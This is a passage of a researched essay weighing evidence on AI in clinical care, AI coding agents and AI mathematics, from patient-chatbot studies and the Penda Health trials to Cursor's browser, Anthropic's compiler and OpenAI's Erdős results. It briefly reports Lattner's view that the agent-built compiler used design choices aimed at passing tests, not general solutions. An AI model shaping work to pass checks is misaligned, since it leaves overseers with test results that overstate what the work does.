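Another trial, on treatment decisions, had a better result. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that 92 doctors worked through five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also took about two minutes longer per case, so part of the gain may have come from thinking for longer.

### Members of the public

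Bean and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford, ran the largest test of ordinary people using a chatbot as Courtney did. They gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. Each participant had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge.

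| | Full case: relevant condition named | Talking to a participant: relevant condition named | Full case: right level of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' own answers were much worse than any of these results. Whichever of the three models they used, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

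Information got lost in two places. First, people often left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the person added more later in only 7 of those. This helps to explain the fall from about 95% to about 69%. Second, when the model did name a relevant condition, the participant failed to list it about half the time. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at choosing among them.

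The models made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Courtney's conversation differed in nearly every important way. She typed in the scan notes line by line, had three years of observations to draw on, and took the answer to a surgeon who could check it. Stories about a chatbot's success are likely to come from users like her.

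The study is also limited because its participants were paid £2.25 to act out an illness. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully and read the reply more carefully. Naming the condition matters less than going to the right place for help. The models working alone chose the right place only 56% of the time, so perfect communication would have helped less than one would expect from their 95% success rate at naming conditions.

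Developers often use a second language model to play the patient because it is cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues also tried this, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their scores showed no relationship to real people's scores on the same scenarios.

### The clinics in Nairobi

Neither trial involved a real patient. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, provided a much more realistic test. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and can rarely consult a doctor. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o at set points during a visit. Green means no concerns, yellow means optional advice, and red means a warning the officer must read before going on.

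*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits, comparing visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who did not. Independent doctors reviewed the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The reduction in diagnostic errors amounts to about one avoided for every 18 visits. *Time* magazine covered the result, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

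The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI. The doctors judged written notes, and a tool that prompts an officer to write down a missing detail will make the notes look better whether or not the patient gets better care. When Penda's staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

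A randomised trial was already under way at the same clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

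The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the control group, but after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure with the AI tool were 0.77 times those without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjusting was right because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics (one had 1,088 AI patients and 401 controls, another 90 and 585). Still, the result is weak evidence of a benefit because its direction depends on the adjustment.

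Agweyu and colleagues concluded that any benefit was probably modest. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which is small in absolute terms but would be a quarter of the failures, since about 20 patients per 1,000 had one. The model cost four cents per patient, or $8 for each failure avoided. A health ministry would want to know whether the reduction is real, but the trial was too small to establish that.

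As in the first study, reviewers thought the notes were better with the tool and the diagnoses and treatment plans more appropriate. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and rated 92% as at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%.

Michigan Public (2026) reported these results alongside a story about Njeri, one of Penda's clinical officers. She had heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby, and she credited AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Her story is compatible with the trial, because a few such discoveries among thousands of visits would barely change the failure rate, and a baby sent home with a heart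 defect might look well two weeks later.

### Other trials from 2026

The most favourable trial was in cardiology. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 past patients who might have an inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, a Google system then running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the other without it. Specialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the others.

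That is 14 assessments compared with 26. The trial did not affect any patient's care. The specialists liked the assisted answers partly because they were more complete, and missing or incorrect diagnoses were about as common in both groups. The cardiologists also thought AMIE had probably made up something clinically important in 6.5% of cases. But the trial matched the tool's likely use well, because many places lack the kind of specialist these patients need.

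In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 real patients chat with a later version of AMIE before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched and could step in, but no one needed to stop a conversation. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the study and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. Its list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, and its first choice was right for 56%.

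Even the 90% may be slightly too high. The clinic's doctors received AMIE's list before seeing the patient, and for about half the patients the final diagnosis was a doctor's judgement with no test to confirm it. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in that half. The patients were younger than the clinic's usual ones and had to use a computer, and staff had already ruled out emergencies. Reviewers rated AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors' about equally, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and better value. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care.

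Other results were less encouraging. In September MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reported a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. The model did not make diagnoses of rheumatic disease more accurate, but it reduced the time spent on each case. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week pilot of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in a hospital emergency department. The system caused no safety problems, but clinicians used it less and less over time, according to the *Nature Medicine* summary.

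### Why the model's ability gets lost

A made-up example shows how access to an accurate model can help a doctor so little. Suppose a doctor would get 75 of 100 cases right alone, and a model 90. Both are right in 70 cases, only the model in 20, only the doctor in 5, and neither in 5. If the doctor switches to the model's answer in one of every ten disagreements, regardless of which answer is right, the expected score is 70 + 2 + 4.5, or 76.5. That is only 1.5 more than the doctor would get alone.

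A doctor who always accepted the model's answer would raise their score to 90 but contribute nothing. To score higher, the doctor would have to recognise which of the model's answers are wrong, and a doctor who could do that reliably would need the model less. Watson's users in London had the same difficulty in an extreme form, changing 4 of 426 decisions.

Doctors can also trust a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a test in which 46 doctors made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. Help from a model made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on wrong answers. The researchers had not warned them that some of the model's answers would be wrong.

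These disappointing results seem to have different causes. In Bean's study, the model often didn't get the facts, and people often didn't use its answer. The researchers in Goh's trial didn't measure the cause, though clumsy questions and attachment to a first impression are both plausible. In Nairobi, much of the advice did get through, and the notes improved, but nearly all the patients were going to recover anyway, which left little room for a measurable benefit.

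### Would better models and interfaces help?

The usual reply to these studies is that they tested old models, which is true. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and both Penda studies used GPT-4o. o3 came out less than a year after GPT-4o and solved far more of the cases than it did in Microsoft's test. By late 2026, o3 was also well out of date. The newest model named in any of the trials described here is Gemini 2.5, from 2025.

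A better model had more room to improve on GPT-4o in choosing the right level of care than in naming conditions. When GPT-4o had all the facts, it named a relevant condition in 94.7% of Bean's scenarios, so more medical knowledge could add at most about 5 points. It chose the right level of care in only 64.7%. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but doubt that this would necessarily help real users.

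A model that interviews the patient well could help more. AMIE doesn't rely on people to know which symptoms matter. It asks questions that would help distinguish between the possible diagnoses, then summarises the patient's account so that the patient can correct it. Its 90% comes from real illnesses, so it isn't directly comparable with the 69% in Bean's conversations, but a higher figure is what one would expect if better questions recover the missing facts.

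For clinicians, the design of the tool matters as well. Officers had to click a button to use Penda's first version of AI Consult, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically, and its effect on errors grew after Penda began encouraging officers to use it. The share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests officers were learning from the warnings. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues argue that early studies treated AI as a tool when it could be an active collaborator, and they tested ways for a clinician and a model to work through a diagnosis together.

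The reply is therefore plausible, and the cardiology trial gives it some direct support, but for patients' health it is still a prediction. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial in clinics like Penda's would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions, over ten times as many as they enrolled.

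## Software built by AI agents, 2024 to 2026

A chatbot gives its user advice, but a coding agent can also write files, run programs and read the error messages. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced an agent called Devin as "the first AI software engineer".

*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) offered a set of videos and one success rate as evidence for the claim in its title. In the best-known video, Devin took a job from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and got a computer vision model running. The success rate came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source projects. An agent has to change a project's code so that a set of tests passes. Devin solved 13.86% of a random quarter of the problems. The previous record was 1.96%, or 4.80% for a model that was told which files to edit.

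The software developer Carl Brown criticized the Upwork video in a video of his own. The client had asked for instructions for setting up the model, but Devin wrote code instead. Some of the bugs it fixed were in files that didn't exist in the original project, so Devin had apparently created those files itself. Brown also said that the project's own instructions made new code unnecessary. If Brown was right, the video doesn't show that Devin did the job the client had posted.

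Cognition later sold Devin for $500 a month, according to Tangermann in Futurism. A team at the research company Answer.AI used it for a month and published every result in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025).

| Kind of task | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 0 | 5 |

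Devin succeeded at the first two tasks the team gave it. It moved data from a note-taking app into a spreadsheet, and it built a planet tracker for someone who gave all the instructions from his phone. It succeeded at only one of the other 18 tasks.

Three successes in 20 is 15%, though with so few tasks the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The 15% is close to the 13.86% benchmark score in Cognition's announcement. The match is partly luck, since the tasks were different, but someone who ignored the videos and relied on the benchmark score would have had about the right expectations.

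The team could not predict which tasks would succeed. None of the nine tasks involving existing code succeeded, but chance alone would produce that pattern about one time in seven. The failures also wasted time. Devin spent more than a day trying to set up something the hosting service didn't support. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote it in 90 minutes.

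### Three projects from early 2026

Two years after Devin's launch, three companies reported much larger projects within about six weeks of each other.

| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's C compiler | Cloudflare's vinext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About a week | Two weeks | Under a week |
| Workers | Up to about 2,000 agents at once | 16 agents | One engineer directing AI |
| Cost | Trillions of tokens | Just under $20,000 | About $1,100 |
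| Lines of code | Over 1 million | 100,000 | About 67,000 |
| Human work it relied on | Web standards, reference images, software libraries | Test suites, an existing compiler | Tests, documentation, a build tool |

Cursor makes a code editor with AI built in. In January, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reported that hundreds of Cursor's agents had worked for close to a week on building a web browser from scratch. Some agents planned the work and others carried it out. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on social media that "we built a browser" and that it "kind of works".

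Two days after Lin's post, the blogger embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser, which means turning its source code into a program that runs, and got 34 errors. The blogger also checked the last 100 saved versions of the code and could not find one that compiled cleanly (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026).

Cursor then added build instructions for the browser. The programmer Simon Willison followed them and got a working window. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reported that Google's homepage looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign floating near one of them. He called the result very impressive.

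According to Lin, the versions were broken because Cursor let agents save code with small errors and relied on other agents to correct them soon afterwards. When Cursor had required every change to be perfect, one small error would set many agents to work on the same fix, which slowed the whole system down. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the system peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour. At that rate, 100 versions cover six minutes of work, so the blogger's search is weaker evidence that the browser had never worked. But Cursor had invited people to look at the code without pointing them to a version that ran.

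The description "from scratch" was also generous, because the agents had copies of the official web standards, compared screenshots of their pages with reference images, and used outside libraries, including one that did part of the page layout. Lin blamed the use of outside libraries on his instructions, which hadn't specified which ones the agents had to do without. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin explained that JavaScript, the language that makes most web pages interactive, was switched off because the agents hadn't finished the part that runs it.

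Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which put it in the bottom 5% of the systems the company sees. The company sells this kind of analysis, but a low score is unsurprising for code that no person had to maintain.

The blogger later built a browser too, working with one agent. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, the project took three days and came to 20,000 lines of code, with no outside Rust libraries. This suggested that one person and one agent could complete such a project without a swarm of agents. In a forum reply, Willison wrote that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms were worthwhile.

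### The compiler

Anthropic's project had a clearer target, a C compiler that could compile the Linux operating system. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write it. The compiler can build a version of Linux that starts up on three processor families, though it needs help with one of them. It also compiles several large databases and the game Doom, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

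The agents worked without supervision, but Carlini put most of his effort into their working environment, finding good test suites, watching for mistakes and writing new tests to catch them. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they got stuck because all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, a mature compiler written by people, as a reference. A program compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system failed, Claude's compiler had mishandled at least one of its files, and further rounds could narrow down which. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

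Carlini acknowledged several limitations. The compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output for that stage was too big to fit. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of producing a program, were still buggy. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed.

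Users reported other faults on the project's page, including that the compiler couldn't compile "hello world" without extra setup. "Hello world" is the tiny program that beginners write first.

The most useful outside review is *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), by Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang. He called the project a milestone and compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early on. He found nothing new in its design. Several design choices looked to him like ways to pass the tests instead of general solutions, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suites. The agents had no internet access, but Lattner wrote that the model had clearly learned from the code of GCC and of LLVM, the software Clang is built on. He didn't consider this a fault, because he had learned from GCC himself.

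Carlini had given earlier models the same task, a comparison most demonstrations lack. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. One run per model is too few to estimate a success rate, but a series of runs on the same task is much better evidence of progress than a single success.

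### The Next.js rewrite

Next.js is a popular framework for building websites, made by the hosting company Vercel and easiest to run on Vercel's servers. Vercel's rival Cloudflare wanted a version that would run well on its own servers, and had already tried once to build one and failed. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner described using Claude to write a replacement called vinext, which covered 94% of the functions Next.js offers programmers.

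Faulkner said the task suited AI because Next.js has thorough documentation and thousands of tests, many of which he copied into the new project. Vite, an existing build tool, also handled much of the hardest work. Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, then gave it one task at a time and merged the code if the tests passed. He regularly had to redirect Claude, and some of its contributions were wrong.

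The announcement's first paragraph said that customers were already running vinext in production. Gergely noted in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the details came more than 1,000 words later. The only customer named had put it on a beta site, and Faulkner described vinext as experimental and untested with serious traffic. Gergely was still impressed and estimated that AI had made the rewrite at least 100 times faster.

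Security researchers found problems within days. Vercel's chief executive, posting as @rauchg, announced that his company had found seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. Vercel had an obvious interest in reporting flaws, but Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) independently reported some of the same ones. Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, ran its own agent on the code overnight and got 45 findings. A researcher checked them by hand and kept 24, including four rated critical and a few that concerned only code quality.

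Hacktron attributed the flaws to gaps in the tests, which checked whether vinext did what it should but didn't check for most of the things it should never do. For example, the tests sent one request at a time, so they could not reveal that one visitor might receive another's private data when many people used a site at once. Next.js avoided some of these problems through undocumented rules that its developers had added after earlier incidents. PentesterLab (2026) wrote that this knowledge "was not in any spec". Cloudflare fixed the reported flaws. Hacktron added that first versions written by people are just as fragile.

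### Long work and usable software

People who called these projects breakthroughs and people who called them worthless were often judging different claims: that agents can work productively for days on a large, well-defined task, and that they can produce software people would want to use. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues blame much of the disagreement over the browser and the compiler on reports that didn't make clear which claim was being tested.

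The evidence for the first claim is good. Cursor's system ran for a week without anyone steering it and produced a browser that displayed real web pages. About a year earlier, in Answer.AI's trial, Devin got stuck trying to extract a list of papers from Google Scholar's web pages. The claim doesn't depend on whether the browser could replace Chrome, and Lin told Willison that nobody had intended the browser to be usable.

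The second claim needs evidence about speed, security, and whether people can repair the code later. None of the three projects did well on all of these. Of the three, vinext came closest to ordinary use and was the only one an engineer directed throughout. But it also had the easiest task, because so much of the design already existed. The comparison therefore can't show how much the engineer's help mattered.

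"We built a browser" suggests a browser that people can use. If Cursor had instead announced that 2,000 agents could share one codebase for a week without breaking it, few people would have complained about a missing JavaScript engine, but fewer people would have read the post.

### Did AI make programmers faster?

None of these projects had a comparison group. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists on major open-source projects, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

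The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been about 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

The gap between programmers' impressions and the measured results may be the most lasting finding, because most claims about AI and programming rest on what programmers say. The slowdown was measured among people who knew their projects extremely well and used the tools of early 2025. METR (2025) was concerned that readers would conclude that AI tools were not useful in general. It had recently published research showing that AI could complete tasks that take people an hour or two. The two results are compatible, because an agent can complete a task correctly without saving time for an expert who has to explain the task and check the answer.

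METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI, and that new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new recruits, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

The bigger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. For example, if a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, AI saves 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the study, the researchers will measure no saving.

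That example depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial gave reason to doubt that they can, though the second gave slightly more support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the second trial's data, estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others and 6% overall. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers raised the overall estimate to about 20%, but the analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect.

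METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) called the new data an unreliable signal. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR said AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much. Some people nevertheless posted that METR had found an 18% productivity gain, and *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrected them. The original slowdown had also spread as a single number without its conditions.

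### Passing the tests

SWE-bench scores later rose far above Devin's 13.86%. A solution counts as correct on the benchmark if it passes the tests, and METR wanted to know whether the projects' maintainers would accept the code.

Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder. METR (2026) found that they would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. LeadDev puts the share at between half and two thirds, depending on the model. On average, maintainers would merge the code at a rate 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to the summary on daily.dev. Some of the rejected solutions were badly written, and others broke other parts of the project or failed to fix the problem.

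Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also mixed in human-written code that the projects had previously accepted. If, hypothetically, maintainers approved 80% of that code and 40% of the agents' code, the agents' adjusted approval rate would be 50% (40 divided by 80), because maintainers would have rejected a fifth of even the previously accepted code. The finding that about half would be rejected already includes this adjustment.

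The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work. Human contributors usually read the comments on rejected code and try again, so METR did not claim to have found a basic limit on what agents can do. Benchmark scores can also be too low. OpenAI points out that some tests were written to check one particular solution and may reject a different but correct one.

### Doubts that later agents overtook

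Johno Whitaker of Answer.AI wrote that the tasks Devin could do were so small that he might as well do them himself. But by late 2026, coding agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Devin's failures with existing code are also outdated evidence of what agents can do. In the post about the browser, Lin described agents that spent three weeks moving Cursor's own product from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The new version was passing Cursor's automatic checks but still needed careful review. Another agent made video rendering 25 times faster in a forthcoming product, and Cursor accepted that code. In early January 2026, Willison predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and Cursor published its attempt within days.

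A stronger model will pass more tests, but that doesn't resolve the doubts about security and code quality if the tests don't check whether code is safe or easy to maintain. METR found some evidence, which it considered weaker than its main result, that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than benchmark scores. Stronger agents can also look for flaws, as Hacktron's did overnight, and a company could run one before release. Repeating the maintainers' review with agents from late 2026, and letting the agents respond to comments, would show how much of the gap between approval and benchmark scores remains.

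## Mathematics, science and computer security, 2025 to 2026

A mathematical proof is either valid or invalid, whereas people can dispute the quality of AI-written software for months. Yet one of the first major claims about chatbots and unsolved mathematics was quickly discredited, even though nobody had found a mistake in the proofs.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't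 know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, had described the same results more carefully, as problems "listed as open". He and a colleague had been using the model to look for forgotten solutions, which it did well. Weil wrongly presented this success at searching the literature as an example of the model solving problems itself.

Claims that AI has solved an open problem are easy to get wrong because someone has to confirm both that the proof is right and that nobody had found one before. A computer can often check the proof, but a search for earlier solutions can always miss something. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced on Christmas morning that a chatbot had solved Problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had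 resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. By 4 January, Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

That month, Google DeepMind researchers said they had run Gemini on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. They reported new and old solutions separately: Gemini solved four of the conjectures and found existing solutions to nine more. Counting all 13 as new mathematics would have overstated the number of new solutions more than threefold.

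### Two famous counterexamples

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found that a rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same was true of every arrangement.

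The model proved that it isn't. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. With an exponent this small, n^1.014 is only twice as large as n when there are about 3 × 10^21 points. No one could confirm the result by drawing the points and counting pairs, so it depended on a proof.

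Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the argument and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The proof starts from Erdős's grid, whose points can be treated as numbers of the form a + bi. Each difference of length exactly 1 between two numbers acts as a shift that takes a point to another point one unit away. The aim is to find many such shifts and a set of points for which most shifted points stay in the set. Erdős worked in one number system, while the model used an endless sequence of ever larger ones, in which the numbers of shifts and of points both grow exponentially. The number of shifts is therefore at least a fixed power of the number of points, as the result requires.

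Sawin explained that people had missed this because moving from Erdős's number system to any single larger one gives essentially the same bound, with no hint that a sequence of larger ones would do better.

Nine mathematicians outside OpenAI wrote the paper, and one of them, Timothy Gowers, said he would have recommended the AI's result to a leading journal "without any hesitation". That establishes that an AI had solved a famous open problem. Choosing which successes to report doesn't affect whether a theorem is true, though it can leave a story about a diagnosis with almost no value as evidence.

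How the problem was selected affects what can be concluded about the model. OpenAI had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but the announcement didn't give the number. After checking the proof, the company measured how often its models could solve this one problem with different amounts of computing. This is a useful test of how repeatable the success was, but it doesn't show how the model did on the rest of the collection. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warned that a result like this leaves out the occasions when an AI's claimed proof was wrong. She also thought that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the AI's, but nobody had a reason to assemble them.

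Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample "by trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky", although he didn't say this had happened. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI acknowledged in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". It applied known tools from a distant field to a problem where nobody had made them work.

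In July came a counterexample that almost anyone could check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, which turn one list of numbers into another list of the same length. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If it is never zero, the map can be undone locally, meaning that two points very close together never land on the same spot. The conjecture said that such a map can then be undone everywhere. It is false in three dimensions, and this map shows it:

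F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second coordinate is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Calculating the determinant takes longer but is routine algebra.

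The mathematician Terence Tao called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Readers can therefore check it themselves without having to trust the company, the model or a panel of experts. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had checked the map with proof software by 20 July, the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

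Tao also thought the map would be very hard to find by brute force. For a map of this size, making the determinant constant means satisfying about 1,299 equations, and a typical polynomial of the right degree has only 120 adjustable coefficients. Blind trial and error would be unlikely to produce such a map, so this success is also some evidence of ability. Tao explains the trick behind the map in his post. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic can be split back into such a pair in three ways, so three different starting points lead to the same result.

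Levent Alpöge, who announced the map, said that Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and that Claude Fable, an AI system, had done work that led to the answer. No calculation can confirm how the credit should be divided, because that depends on what the people involved say they did.

### Four thousand problems

By August readers were asking how many problems AI had tried for each reported success. OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances on 1 August, and theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour on Mastodon that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be a success rate of 2%. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported a different complaint from some mathematicians, that OpenAI wasn't following the academic standards expected of people. Wood had raised a related concern in May, when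 the AI's paper failed to cite earlier work with closely related ideas.

On 6 October OpenAI released far more results and disclosed how many problems it had given the model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts concerned 372 problems. The company put the total at about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The manuscripts therefore reported solutions or progress on about 9.3% of the problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

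The rate for full solutions is lower. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems tried.

| Effort in 2026 | Problems tried | New full solutions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
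| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | About 234 | 5.9% |

The systems were tested on different problems, and nobody knows how hard each set was, so the table doesn't show that the last system was ten times as good as the first. In May, DeepMind used only Erdős problems that someone had already written in formal logic, while OpenAI's results cover most areas of mathematics. Leech and colleagues also point out that the October rate is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, which may only mean that the earlier problems were easier.

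Even 5.9% is a remarkable success rate for open problems. A person who solved one in seventeen of those they tried, across most of mathematics, would be the most productive mathematician alive. A low rate also matters much less in mathematics than in banking or medicine, because people can check the answers and throw away the failures.

Failed attempts also take money and time. In May, DeepMind reported a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that was the cost of each attempt, each solution cost about 39 times as much, or nearly $12,000 at $300 an attempt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If that figure leaves out failures, and they took as long, the true average is about 32 hours per result.

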